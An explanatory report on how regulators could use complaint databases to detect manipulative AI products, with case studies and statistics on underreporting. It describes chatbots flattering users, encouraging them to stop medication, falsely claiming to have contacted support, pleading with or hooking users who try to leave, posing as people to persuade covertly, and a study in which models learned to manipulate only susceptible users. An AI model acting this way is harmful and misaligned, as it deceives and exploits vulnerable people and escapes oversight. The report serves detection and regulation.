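# Using public complaints to detect manipulative AI when some complaints are strategic

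## What complaint databases are and what counts as manipulative AI

A complaint database is a collection of complaints, or reports, that members of the public send to an organisation about bad experiences with named products. Each complaint is one person's account. Regulators keep these databases because they cannot see most harm as it happens. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) takes reports of illness after vaccination, and SaferProducts.gov takes reports of dangerous household goods. A channel is the form, rules and staff through which a complaint arrives, and its administrator is the body in charge of it.

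AI products that manipulate their users are hard to detect through complaints. A toaster that catches fire leaves obvious damage, but a person whom a chatbot talks into a bad decision appears to have made their own choice. So we need to define manipulation first.

### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, contains a usable definition. Article 5(1)(a) bans a practice when four conditions hold together:

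1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It appreciably impairs people's ability to decide on an informed basis, and they take a decision they would otherwise not have taken.
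4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. It does not require intent. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe, for example, a system that picks up manipulative habits from its training data or from training on human ratings. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong will usually fall outside the ban if its provider warned users and built in safeguards.

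Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where the exploitation materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Unlike point (a), it does not require proof that informed decision-making was appreciably impaired, since the person's situation already reduces it. Loneliness does not count as such a situation, so a user of a companion chatbot, which offers friendship or romance, has to rely on point (a) if loneliness is their only vulnerability.

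One of the Commission's examples of a system banned under point (a) is a companion app that imitates human emotion so well that users become emotionally dependent on it, with effects that can extend to suicidal behaviour. One of its examples under point (b) is a system that identifies older people with reduced cognitive capacity and steers them into deceptive investment schemes that use up their savings. The Commission also describes a lawful companion app that has the same human-like design and keeps people engaged without fostering unhealthy attachment or doing serious harm.

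Much therefore depends on what counts as "significant" harm, which the Act does not define. The European Commission would weigh how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. Bruises and passing discomfort do not qualify. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the authoritative interpretation of the Act rests with the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

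Under Article 113 of the EU AI Act, both bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the chapter on penalties since 2 August 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the European Union amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but did not change points (a) and (b).

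Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants the bans read narrowly. Someone who reads incoming complaints needs a broader definition, since no single complaint is likely to establish all four conditions. A user can describe what the chatbot wrote, what she then did and how it harmed her, but she cannot see the training data or the provider's safeguards. For sorting complaints, a manipulative AI deployment is therefore an AI product in use that steers people's choices by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement, and harms them as a result. Investigators can decide later whether the harm is legally significant.

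### How the CFPB handles a complaint

A cardholder who cannot get her bank to drop a fee can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). She names the bank and the product, describes the problem in her own words, and attaches any documents she has. Staff first check whether the case is theirs to handle. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), about 6.6 million complaints arrived in 2025, roughly twice as many as the year before. The agency sent 90% of them to companies, referred 3% to other regulators and judged 7% not actionable.

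The CFPB forwarded 97% of the complaints it sent to companies within a day. The bank then has 15 calendar days to answer both the cardholder and the CFPB in writing. If it needs longer, it sends an interim explanation first and a final answer within 60 days. Companies answered on time in 99.6% of cases.

The bank also picks the category under which the case closes. "Closed with monetary relief" means the bank paid, for instance by refunding the fee. "Closed with non-monetary relief" covers remedies such as a corrected credit record or an end to a debt collector's calls. "Closed with explanation" means the customer got only a written answer. Across all products in 2025, less than 1% of responses were closed with monetary relief, 37% with non-monetary relief and 53% with explanation. Cardholders got monetary relief more often than most, in 12% of responses.

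Another 9% of responses were administrative. The company can reply that the complaint is a duplicate, concerns a different company, or belongs with another regulator. It can also choose "Alerted CFPB", the category for suspected fraud, scams, litigation and complaints sent by an unauthorised third party. Complaints marked "Alerted CFPB" never appear in the public database, and those marked as duplicates are left out of the totals. The accused company therefore has some influence over which complaints outsiders can count. CFPB staff review the categories. The most common mismatch they find is a company choosing "explanation" when the customer had received relief, so the relief figures are probably a little low.

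This procedure serves the cardholder reasonably well, but it is the same whether or not three hundred other customers complained about the same fee.

### How VAERS handles a report

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Each report gives the vaccine, the adverse event and some demographic details of the patient. A single report is weak evidence that the vaccine caused the event, because people fall ill after vaccination for many reasons. The agencies therefore look for events that are reported with a given vaccine more often than the baseline frequency would predict. When they find one, they investigate the possible link and notify the parties concerned.

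*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Doctors noticed individual cases first, and early discussion treated the problem as general. Later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the elevated risk was confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking down the reports by demographic group would have shown this sooner.

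They are more critical of the CFPB. They know of no enforcement action or legislation that has come out of its complaint database, and they attribute this to its focus on settling cases one by one. The first claim is uncertain because they may have missed some cases, and the CFPB does analyse complaint narratives for recurring issues as part of its monitoring. Their explanation is better supported, because several academic teams have found troubling patterns by studying the same complaints in bulk. This suggests that the limitation comes from how the agency uses the data.

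### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a general scheme for AI systems, modelled on VAERS and similar systems in aviation and medicine, and call it aggregated individual reporting. It has three parts:

- **Individual reports.** People whom a particular system affects, whether users or others such as their relatives, describe specific experiences with it.
- **Aggregation.** The administrator collects the reports over time and interprets them together, in order to describe how the system behaves.
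- **Action that depends on the result.** Certain patterns in the reports lead the administrator to do something, such as open an investigation, warn the public or withdraw a version of the product.

The CFPB's procedure has plenty of the first part, but its standard response addresses individual complaints. VAERS has all three parts. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

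Dai and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot excessively flattering, and it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples on X, the posts spread, and about a week later OpenAI withdrew the update. Dai and colleagues conjecture that likes and reposts helped by showing that many people had the same problem. Around the same time, Reddit threads described severe mental health crises after long use of ChatGPT, including what users called spiritual delusions. National magazines covered these accounts, but OpenAI made no comparable response. Dai and colleagues suspect that Reddit, where people read individual stories, is worse at showing how many people share a problem. They acknowledge a simpler explanation that seems at least as likely, which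 is that a company can roll back an update in a day but has no such easy fix for delusions that build up over weeks of conversation.

What an operator of a complaint channel knows and can do also depends on who it is. A company that collects reports on its own chatbot knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the reports. A customer organisation, such as a hospital that uses an AI note-taking tool, can press the vendor but cannot alter the product itself. An outside body, such as a regulator or a charity, can apply legal or public pressure but knows almost nothing beyond what the reports contain.

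### Catalogues built from news stories

Two well-known collections of AI accidents look like complaint databases but work quite differently. Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors sort it into separate events. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a language model to classify clusters of articles from a news service as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) or neither. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the first and 14,530 incidents and hazards in the second.

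In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors account for 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so the catalogue partly reflects what those people happen to read. The OECD monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article published a week after the first reports can be counted as a separate event. Both catalogues are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but their totals cannot show that one product harms its users more than a rival does. Each entry represents a news event, and the person affected may never have reported anything.

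Mengesha and colleagues give a sense of how much such a catalogue misses. They estimated that in 2025, chatbots in the US encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with people seeking support. When they removed duplicates and general trend pieces from the OECD monitor's matches for that year, three individual cases remained. The estimate is rough because it applies percentages that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to the whole market. It also covers bad answers, while the news reports cover deaths and injuries. Still, the estimate would have to be off by an enormous amount to close the gap.

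### The funnel between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues explain such gaps with a funnel of six stages that an incident must pass through before it enters a public database. They had news-based catalogues in mind, but the stages fit complaint channels with small changes. Suppose a widower pays for a companion chatbot that pleads with him each time he tries to cancel.

The first stage is detection, which requires harm that someone can notice. A small monthly fee or slowly deepening isolation can go unnoticed. According to the Commission's guidelines, psychological harm may accumulate for a long time before it becomes apparent. Sudden, dramatic injuries are far easier to notice.

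The next step is attribution, in which someone must recognise the AI product as the cause. Manipulation differs most from other defects at this step. If the pleading works, the widower believes he stayed because he wanted to, and by definition he cannot name techniques that work below conscious awareness.

Recording a case requires surviving evidence, but the user may have deleted the conversations out of embarrassment, or the app may not keep them. Disclosure then requires that the record reach somebody willing to report it. Shame, poor command of the language, lack of time and confidentiality terms all reduce the number of cases disclosed. People with money and a public voice are more likely to have their cases disclosed.

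Capture is the stage where complaint channels have a real advantage. A news catalogue needs a journalist to write the story and a contributor or program to pick it up, while the widower only has to find the complaint form. The last stage is scope, which is whether the report fits what the database covers. The CFPB judged 7% of complaints not actionable and referred 3% elsewhere, which gives an idea of the losses at this stage even in a well-known channel.

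The biases multiply. As a hypothetical example, if half the harms that reached each stage got through it, one in 64 would end up in the database. If only 40% got through, about one in 244 would. Two products that do equal harm could therefore differ almost fourfold in complaints because the users of one are slightly less likely to get through each stage.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a regulator runs a complaint channel for five companion chatbots with 10 million users in total. One of them, Chatbot K, has 1 million users, so its base share, meaning its share of all users the channel covers, is 10%.

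In Dai and colleagues' terms, the regulator is an outside administrator and the five chatbots are the systems under evaluation. Users and the people close to them may report. The regulator knows how many users each product has, an advantage that outside bodies often lack.

In one quarter, 1,000 reports of manipulation arrive, 240 of them about Chatbot K. Staff find that 100 of these 240 have identical text. They do not know who wrote it, or how many of the 10 million users were harmed but did not report it.

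## Which kinds of manipulation people complain about

Before a harm is recorded, the victim, a relative or a friend must first notice it, blame the AI product and speak up. People do this far more readily for some kinds of manipulation than for others. In the best-documented cases, the response ranged from mass ridicule within days to four months of silence.

### The GPT-4o update, which users noticed at once

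OpenAI began to release its update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as they intended. They changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This timeline comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

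OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the user ratings and later called this the wrong decision.

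The public reacted very differently. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, complained that the model was calling users brilliant and even divine, and added, "That's manipulation." Other people tested how far the flattery would go. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Bloomberg reported this exchange, which also appears in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode.

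Users approved of the model in the test but protested a few days later, partly because they learned on X that it was praising everyone. Each person in an A/B test rates only their own conversations, and praise is pleasant to someone who does not know that everybody else is getting it too. The change was also sudden, so regular users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. Dai and colleagues add that the problem affected nearly all users and made for funny or alarming posts. A flaw that harms a small group in a dull way would probably draw less protest.

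It is less clear how much the posts contributed to the rollback. OpenAI mentions user feedback as one of several signals its staff were watching, but does not say which one persuaded them. The user who feigned an eating disorder was testing the chatbot and had not been manipulated. A channel open only to people who had suffered harm would have rejected that report.

### Training on user feedback

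Part of the problem began with a simpler form of user feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's replies with one or more reward signals and adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the two buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

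In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else.

This is close to the worst case for a complaint channel, since 98% of users have nothing to report and the other 2% are giving a thumbs-up. The users in the experiment were simulated, and it may be harder to tell which real people are susceptible. The GPT-4o episode supports half of the finding, since a company trained a real product partly on user ratings and the product became more manipulative. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out susceptible people. It flattered almost everybody, so almost everybody could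 see it. A model that flattered only lonely or grandiose users might have passed the same A/B test and drawn very few complaints.

### Delusions, which relatives often notice first

When a user develops delusions over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, that user is usually the last to see the problem.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, receives some of these complaints. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on a freedom of information request for one year of complaints about ChatGPT, which returned 93. Over a longer period, the magazine Wired counted about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the FTC had received by August 2025. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, so Gizmodo's figure comes to one complaint for every 7.5 million weekly users. Many of those users live outside the United States and would never write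 to the FTC, but the rate is tiny even after a generous allowance for that.

Many of the 93 complaints had nothing to do with manipulation. Some people could not cancel a subscription, and others had lost money to a fake ChatGPT site. One person followed the chatbot's advice on cleaning a washing machine and burned their skin. Gizmodo printed eight complaints, most of them about delusions or emotional harm. The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo could not check any of them.

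A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had looked for a phone number for OpenAI and found none. If her account is right, the chatbot was turning her son against the people most likely to report it.

People who complained on their own behalf had usually stopped believing what the AI told them. A user in Florida described a long spiritual and emotional relationship with ChatGPT and wrote that they "eventually" realised it was synthetic. A user in Pennsylvania complained that ChatGPT had repeatedly claimed to have contacted human support staff and saved the user's writing, when it had done neither. The user found out when they asked for the files and got mostly blank documents. Deception about a checkable fact can end when the user checks it, but a user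 who believes in a private spiritual mission may never encounter a fact that contradicts it.

Other complainants noticed that something was wrong and blamed ChatGPT, but for a different offence. One from North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing more than 240 pieces of intellectual property, along with their "soulprint". One from Louisiana wrote that ChatGPT had deliberately induced delusions to extract information. Staff who sort complaints by the stated grievance would probably file the first under intellectual property, where nobody looking for manipulation would find it. It is impossible to tell from the letters whether ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs or merely failed to challenge them.

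Friends can notice problems that the user cannot, sometimes by accident. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* opens with a man who offered to look at a friend's programming project and, because he could read code, saw that none of it made sense. A user who lives alone and talks to the chatbot about private matters has no friend who would see the problem this way.

In September 2025, the FTC sent letters to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI about the potential harms of companion chatbots to children and teenagers (Fortune, 2025). These complaints probably didn't prompt the letters, since every complainant whose age appears in Gizmodo's selection was 30 or older. Lawsuits by parents against chatbot companies are a more likely cause. A year later, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher,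 2026) covered a further reported investigation.

### Covert persuasion on Reddit, which nobody reported

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They did not tell the users or the moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the archive that the moderators later released, which contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The researchers had run 34 accounts, and PC Gamer reported over 1,700 comments.

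The system wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post, used a language model to compare them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. For some replies, it first used other models to guess the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the accounts claimed a personal identity in 43% of comments and argued from first-hand experience in 65%. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

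The researchers' draft paper, quoted by iAfrica, reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often users marked their view as changed. It also said that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The researchers had an interest in this claim, and users may have been suspicious without writing it down. But the claim is consistent with the rest of the record, since the moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers on 17 March 2025, after it had ended.

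The users had little evidence to go on. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so almost nobody saw two of them in one discussion, and it is hard to ask a self-described assault survivor for proof. In other settings, people do ask whether they are talking to a bot. *RealityTest* (2026) collected Reddit threads in which people wondered about this, many of them from dating forums. Someone looking for a partner has a lot at stake and often a long conversation to judge from. Their suspicions can also be wrong. One thread came from a dating app user whose match had mistaken them for a bot and stopped replying.

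Reddit had more success than its users at detecting the fake accounts. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the AI Incident Database's copy of the moderators' public announcement, mentions accounts that Reddit had already removed. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports Reddit's statement that it had detected many of the fake accounts itself. Unlike a user reading one comment, a platform can look at sign-ups and posting patterns across many accounts.

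The complaints came after the moderators' announcement on 26 April 2025. Users were outraged, the moderators complained to the university, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. An analyst with only the complaint dates would place the problem in late April, about six weeks after the moderators heard that the experiment was over. It is debatable whether the experiment harmed anyone in a way that matters to a regulator, since the bots were arguing about opinions, but the same method would work for someone selling a bad investment.

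### Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye

In the Reddit case, nobody can tell which comments might have provoked a complaint, because the users did not know what they were reading. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) comes closer to an answer by studying what companion chatbots do when a user says goodbye and which of their tactics people resent.

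They first found that between 11% and 23% of conversations on three chatbots contained a farewell, and that longer conversations were more likely to contain one. Then they audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, held four exchanges with the companion and announced that it was leaving. The team then classified the companion's last reply. The replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure is 37% of 1,200 farewells, but that percentage excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, it is 31%.

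In the next experiment, 1,161 US adults talked for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies, with the neutral reply made curter. They rated how likely they would be to leave the app, criticise it to others or hold the company responsible.

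| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to criticise the app or warn others (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 35.5 |
| Curiosity hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 35.6 |
| Restraint: the companion grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 67.3 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 52.0 |
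| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 39.2 |
| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 62.1 |

The curiosity hook, which De Freitas and colleagues classify as an appeal to the fear of missing out, was by far the most effective tactic. It kept people in the conversation for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a neutral farewell. (The paper's abstract puts the largest increase at 14 times, but the averages for messages give closer to 16.) Yet the hook left people no more inclined to warn others, leave the app or want the company punished. When asked directly, people did rate it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, as they did all five tactics.

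Restraint was the second most effective tactic and provoked the most hostility, so more effective tactics do not necessarily draw fewer complaints. People who got the curiosity hook stayed to find out what the "one more thing" was. With the other tactics, anger played a part, and some people stayed to tell the chatbot off. Many were just being polite. In a sample of people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, 43% answered courteously and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages in any group, so a company cannot cite longer sessions as evidence that its users are happy.

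The participants were paid and had a single conversation with a stranger, and an intention to warn others is much weaker than a complaint to a regulator. The neutral reply in the ratings experiment was also rather cold ("Okay. That's all for now"), and people who read it scored 46 out of 100 on wanting to leave the app, so a mild tactic may look more acceptable by comparison than it is. Conversation length made no difference between 5 and 15 minutes, but 15 minutes is too short to form a deep attachment, which could make complaints more or less likely.

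The study produced some unplanned evidence when a participant posted a screenshot of their farewell on Reddit and others from the study joined in. They called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". These words fit the pleading and the arm-grabbing much better than the curiosity hook.

### Social media posts as a source of reports

The GPT-4o posts, the farewell screenshot and some of the first accounts of delusions all appeared on social media, without any official form. A regulator could therefore collect such posts instead of waiting for complaints. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about harm from AI and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

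They checked the filter on 50 posts it had flagged and 50 it had not. They report a precision of 0.70, which means that 15 of the 50 flagged posts were not really about AI harm. At that rate, roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 flagged posts do not belong. They also report a recall, the share of relevant posts that the filter catches, of 0.97, which corresponds to one missed post among the 50 unflagged ones. This is too optimistic for the full collection, where unflagged posts outnumber flagged ones about nine to one. One miss in 50 would then mean around 100,000 missed posts against 400,000 found, a recall of about 0.8. The true figure could be well above or below that, because the estimate is based on a single missed post.

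The sorting was more reliable. Two researchers judged 89% of the category labels correct in a sample of 60 posts, although they had agreed with each other on only 72% of the posts before discussing them.

None of the 47 subcategories covers chatbots that manipulate their own users. The closest are addiction and over-reliance, and severe mental health crises. The categories came from what people wrote, so this is roughly what one would expect if users describe the harm rather than the technique. An analyst looking for manipulation would have to start from posts about dependence, isolation or regret and work back to what the chatbot did.

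One subcategory shows a problem with counting complaints. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over a companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Many of these users had good reasons to miss the model. But a product that makes people dependent on it can draw few complaints while it does so and thousands when the company stops. A regulator who looked at the totals without reading the posts would conclude that the harm came from changing or withdrawing the product, not from the dependence.

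Reddit's users are also younger, more often male, more often American and better educated than the general population, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge. The older people with reduced cognitive capacity whom the European Commission worries about are probably not posting there. Posts are still useful for spotting changes quickly. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of the r/ChatGPT forum in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support appear to have grown substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have seen this growth almost as it happened, but could not have inferred from posts alone how common such use was.

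### Which types produce complaints

In the invented example, the regulator's staff read the 140 reports about Chatbot K that don't share the same text. Most describe a companion that pleads or sulks when the user tries to leave, and a few come from worried relatives. None mentions a curiosity hook. The reports give the regulator some evidence about K's pleading but none about hooks, because users rarely complain about hooks even when a product relies on them. The regulator would have to test the chatbot to find out whether it uses hooks.

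The ranking below is a judgement drawn from the cases above and not a measurement of complaint rates.

| Type of manipulation | Who notices, and when | Likelihood of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, exaggerated flattery of all users (GPT-4o update) | Many users within days, including people testing the chatbot | High |
| Open pleading, guilt or threats (companion farewells) | The user, at once | Fairly high on social media, lower in official channels because each incident is minor |
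| False claims that the user can check (invented contact with support staff) | The user, when the promised result fails to appear | Moderate |
| Delusions built up over weeks | A relative or friend, or the user after the delusion breaks down | Low and late, and sometimes about a different grievance |
| Slowly growing dependence on a companion | Often the user, when the company changes or withdraws the product | Low while it grows, high when it ends, and then directed at the change |
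| Curiosity hooks that prolong a conversation | The user may notice but does not mind | Very low |
| Manipulation of only the most susceptible users (so far shown with simulated users) | Almost nobody, since other users get normal replies | Very low |
| Covert persuasion by bots that pose as people (Zurich experiment) | Nobody on the forum, until someone reveals it | Almost none before disclosure, many afterwards |

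## What complaint counts say when many victims stay silent

A regulator that counts complaints wants to know how many people a product harms. The count depends on how many people use the product, what share of them it harms, and what share of the harmed people complain, which is the reporting rate. Chatbot K has 1 million users and received 240 reports. If 5% of harmed users complained, K harmed 4,800 people, or about one user in 200. If only one in a thousand complained, it harmed 240,000, or nearly one user in four.

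The number of users is the easiest of the three to find, at least for a regulator that can demand it from the companies. Without it, a popular product can look worse than a more dangerous one. Even an accurate figure can mislead, because someone who opened a companion app once and someone who talks to it every night both count as one user.

For nine fraud cases, Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, could fill in the missing numbers. Raval, an economist at the FTC, had the companies' customer records and so knew how many victims each had. Raval compared them with the complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools complaints to government agencies and to the Better Business Bureaus, private bodies that handle complaints about companies. Five of the nine cases give an idea of the spread:

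| Case | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (company's name withheld) | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 | $40 to $90 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | 681,124 | 650 | 0.95 | $90 |
| WinFixer (computer security scans) | 304,493 | 1,062 | 3.5 | $60 |
| Guidance (business coaching) | 6,696 | 193 | 28.8 | $1,600 to $8,000 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 | $2,800 |

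MoneyNow's victims were about 400 times as likely to complain as Case B's. WinFixer drew more complaints than SimplePure although it had fewer than half as many victims, so a regulator ranking the two by complaints would have got the order wrong. The true spread in complaint rates is probably wider, because Raval included only cases with at least 150 complaints, which leaves out the frauds whose victims complained least. Much of the variation is associated with the size of the loss. Victims of a companion chatbot that keeps lonely people paying a small monthly fee would therefore probably complain at a rate closer to Case B's than to MoneyNow's.

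### How few victims complain to an official body

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) analyses three surveys of fraud victims that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases the victim complained to someone other than family and friends, usually the seller or manufacturer (30%) or a bank or other payment company (12%). Only 4.8% of victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. If chatbot users behave similarly, most evidence of manipulation is in the companies' own support queues.

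The share of victims who complained to an agency or a Bureau also varied greatly by type of fraud. It was around 20% for debt-relief schemes but less than 1% for fraudulent weight-loss products. A later paper, *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019), suggests that victims of some frauds may not realise they were cheated. Buyers of a supplement can seldom judge whether it worked, and they may credit it with changes that would have happened anyway. Members of a pyramid scheme may blame their losses on their own lack of ability. Manipulation by a chatbot is similar to weight-loss fraud because its victims seldom recognise it either.

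The FTC adjusts its fraud totals for underreporting, but the results are very uncertain. People reported losing over $12 billion in 2024, according to the FTC's 2026 testimony to Congress. The agency estimates that the true cost that year was as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. For people aged 60 and over, Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, gives reported losses of $3 billion in 2025 and a true cost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, depending on the method. The correction factor is therefore between 4.5 and 40. The FTC has run fraud surveys for two decades and still concedes that the scale of underreporting "is not well understood". The operators of a new complaint channel for AI products will know much less about how many victims stay silent.

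### Who complains

A low reporting rate would do little damage to comparisons if it were the same for everyone, but Raval's nine cases suggest that it is not. Raval matched victims and complainants to the census profile of their postal areas. With income, education, age and several other factors held constant, the ratio of complaints to victims fell by 61% as the share of Black residents rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% as the share of Hispanic residents did. The effect was statistically significant in six of the nine cases for Black areas and in five for Hispanic areas. These differences are between neighbourhoods and may not describe individuals exactly.

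Raval then looked for the cause. The gap remained large even when losses ran to thousands of dollars, which is evidence against the idea that victims in these areas simply didn't know they had been cheated or where to complain. It also remained large for complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus, which is evidence against distrust of the government as the cause. Raval thinks the most likely explanation is lower trust in society generally, but calls the evidence for this limited. If that explanation is right, an advertising campaign that tells people where the form is would do little to close the gap.

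Anderson's surveys point to a smaller difference. Latino victims were less likely to complain, but the differences across racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall. Anderson's headline rate includes complaints to sellers and banks, while Raval counted only complaints that reached the shared database, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Only 4.8% of the surveyed victims went to an official body, which leaves few such people to compare. Raval's data are better for studying who contacts a regulator.

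Raval also proposes a correction, weighting each complaint by the predicted number of victims per complaint in that kind of area. The typical majority-Black area gets about twice the weight of the median area. In 2015, areas where almost everyone was Black filed 30% to 40% more fraud complaints per head than areas with no Black residents. After weighting, their implied rate of victimisation was about 3.5 times as high. Extending the weights from nine cases to all frauds is a large step, and a regulator of chatbots could not take it yet, because it would first need customer records from several proven cases of AI manipulation.

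It could not borrow the weights from another agency either. In *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, Raval compared 7.1 million complaints filed with different organisations from 2014 to 2018. Heavily Hispanic areas complained less than other areas overall, but slightly more to the CFPB. Part of the difference comes from subject matter, since the CFPB handles only financial products. But college-educated areas complained to it at unusually high rates even when Raval compared the same financial topics across agencies.

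### When the form changes

Reporting rates also change over time. On 22 October 2020 the FTC replaced its online complaint form. The old form had seven steps, with an early warning that the FTC could not resolve individual complaints, and people could tell their story only at the sixth step. The new form has two steps, starts with the person's story and includes an invitation to protect their community.

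Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice*, found that completed online complaints jumped by 28% in the month after the change. The number of visitors to the site did not rise, but more of them finished the form. Complaints by telephone and to other agencies showed no similar jump, so a sudden wave of fraud is unlikely to explain the increase. The largest increases were in complaints about telemarketing and impostor scams, which reach many people but take money from few of them.

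Someone who looked only at the totals would have concluded that fraud had risen by more than a quarter. A product's share of complaints is a safer measure. If a better form brought in 28% more reports about every chatbot in the invented example, K would have 307 reports out of 1,280, which is still 24%. The share would change only if the new form suited K's users, or K's kind of harm, better than it suited those of the other chatbots.

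### Estimating the reporting rate from duplicate reports

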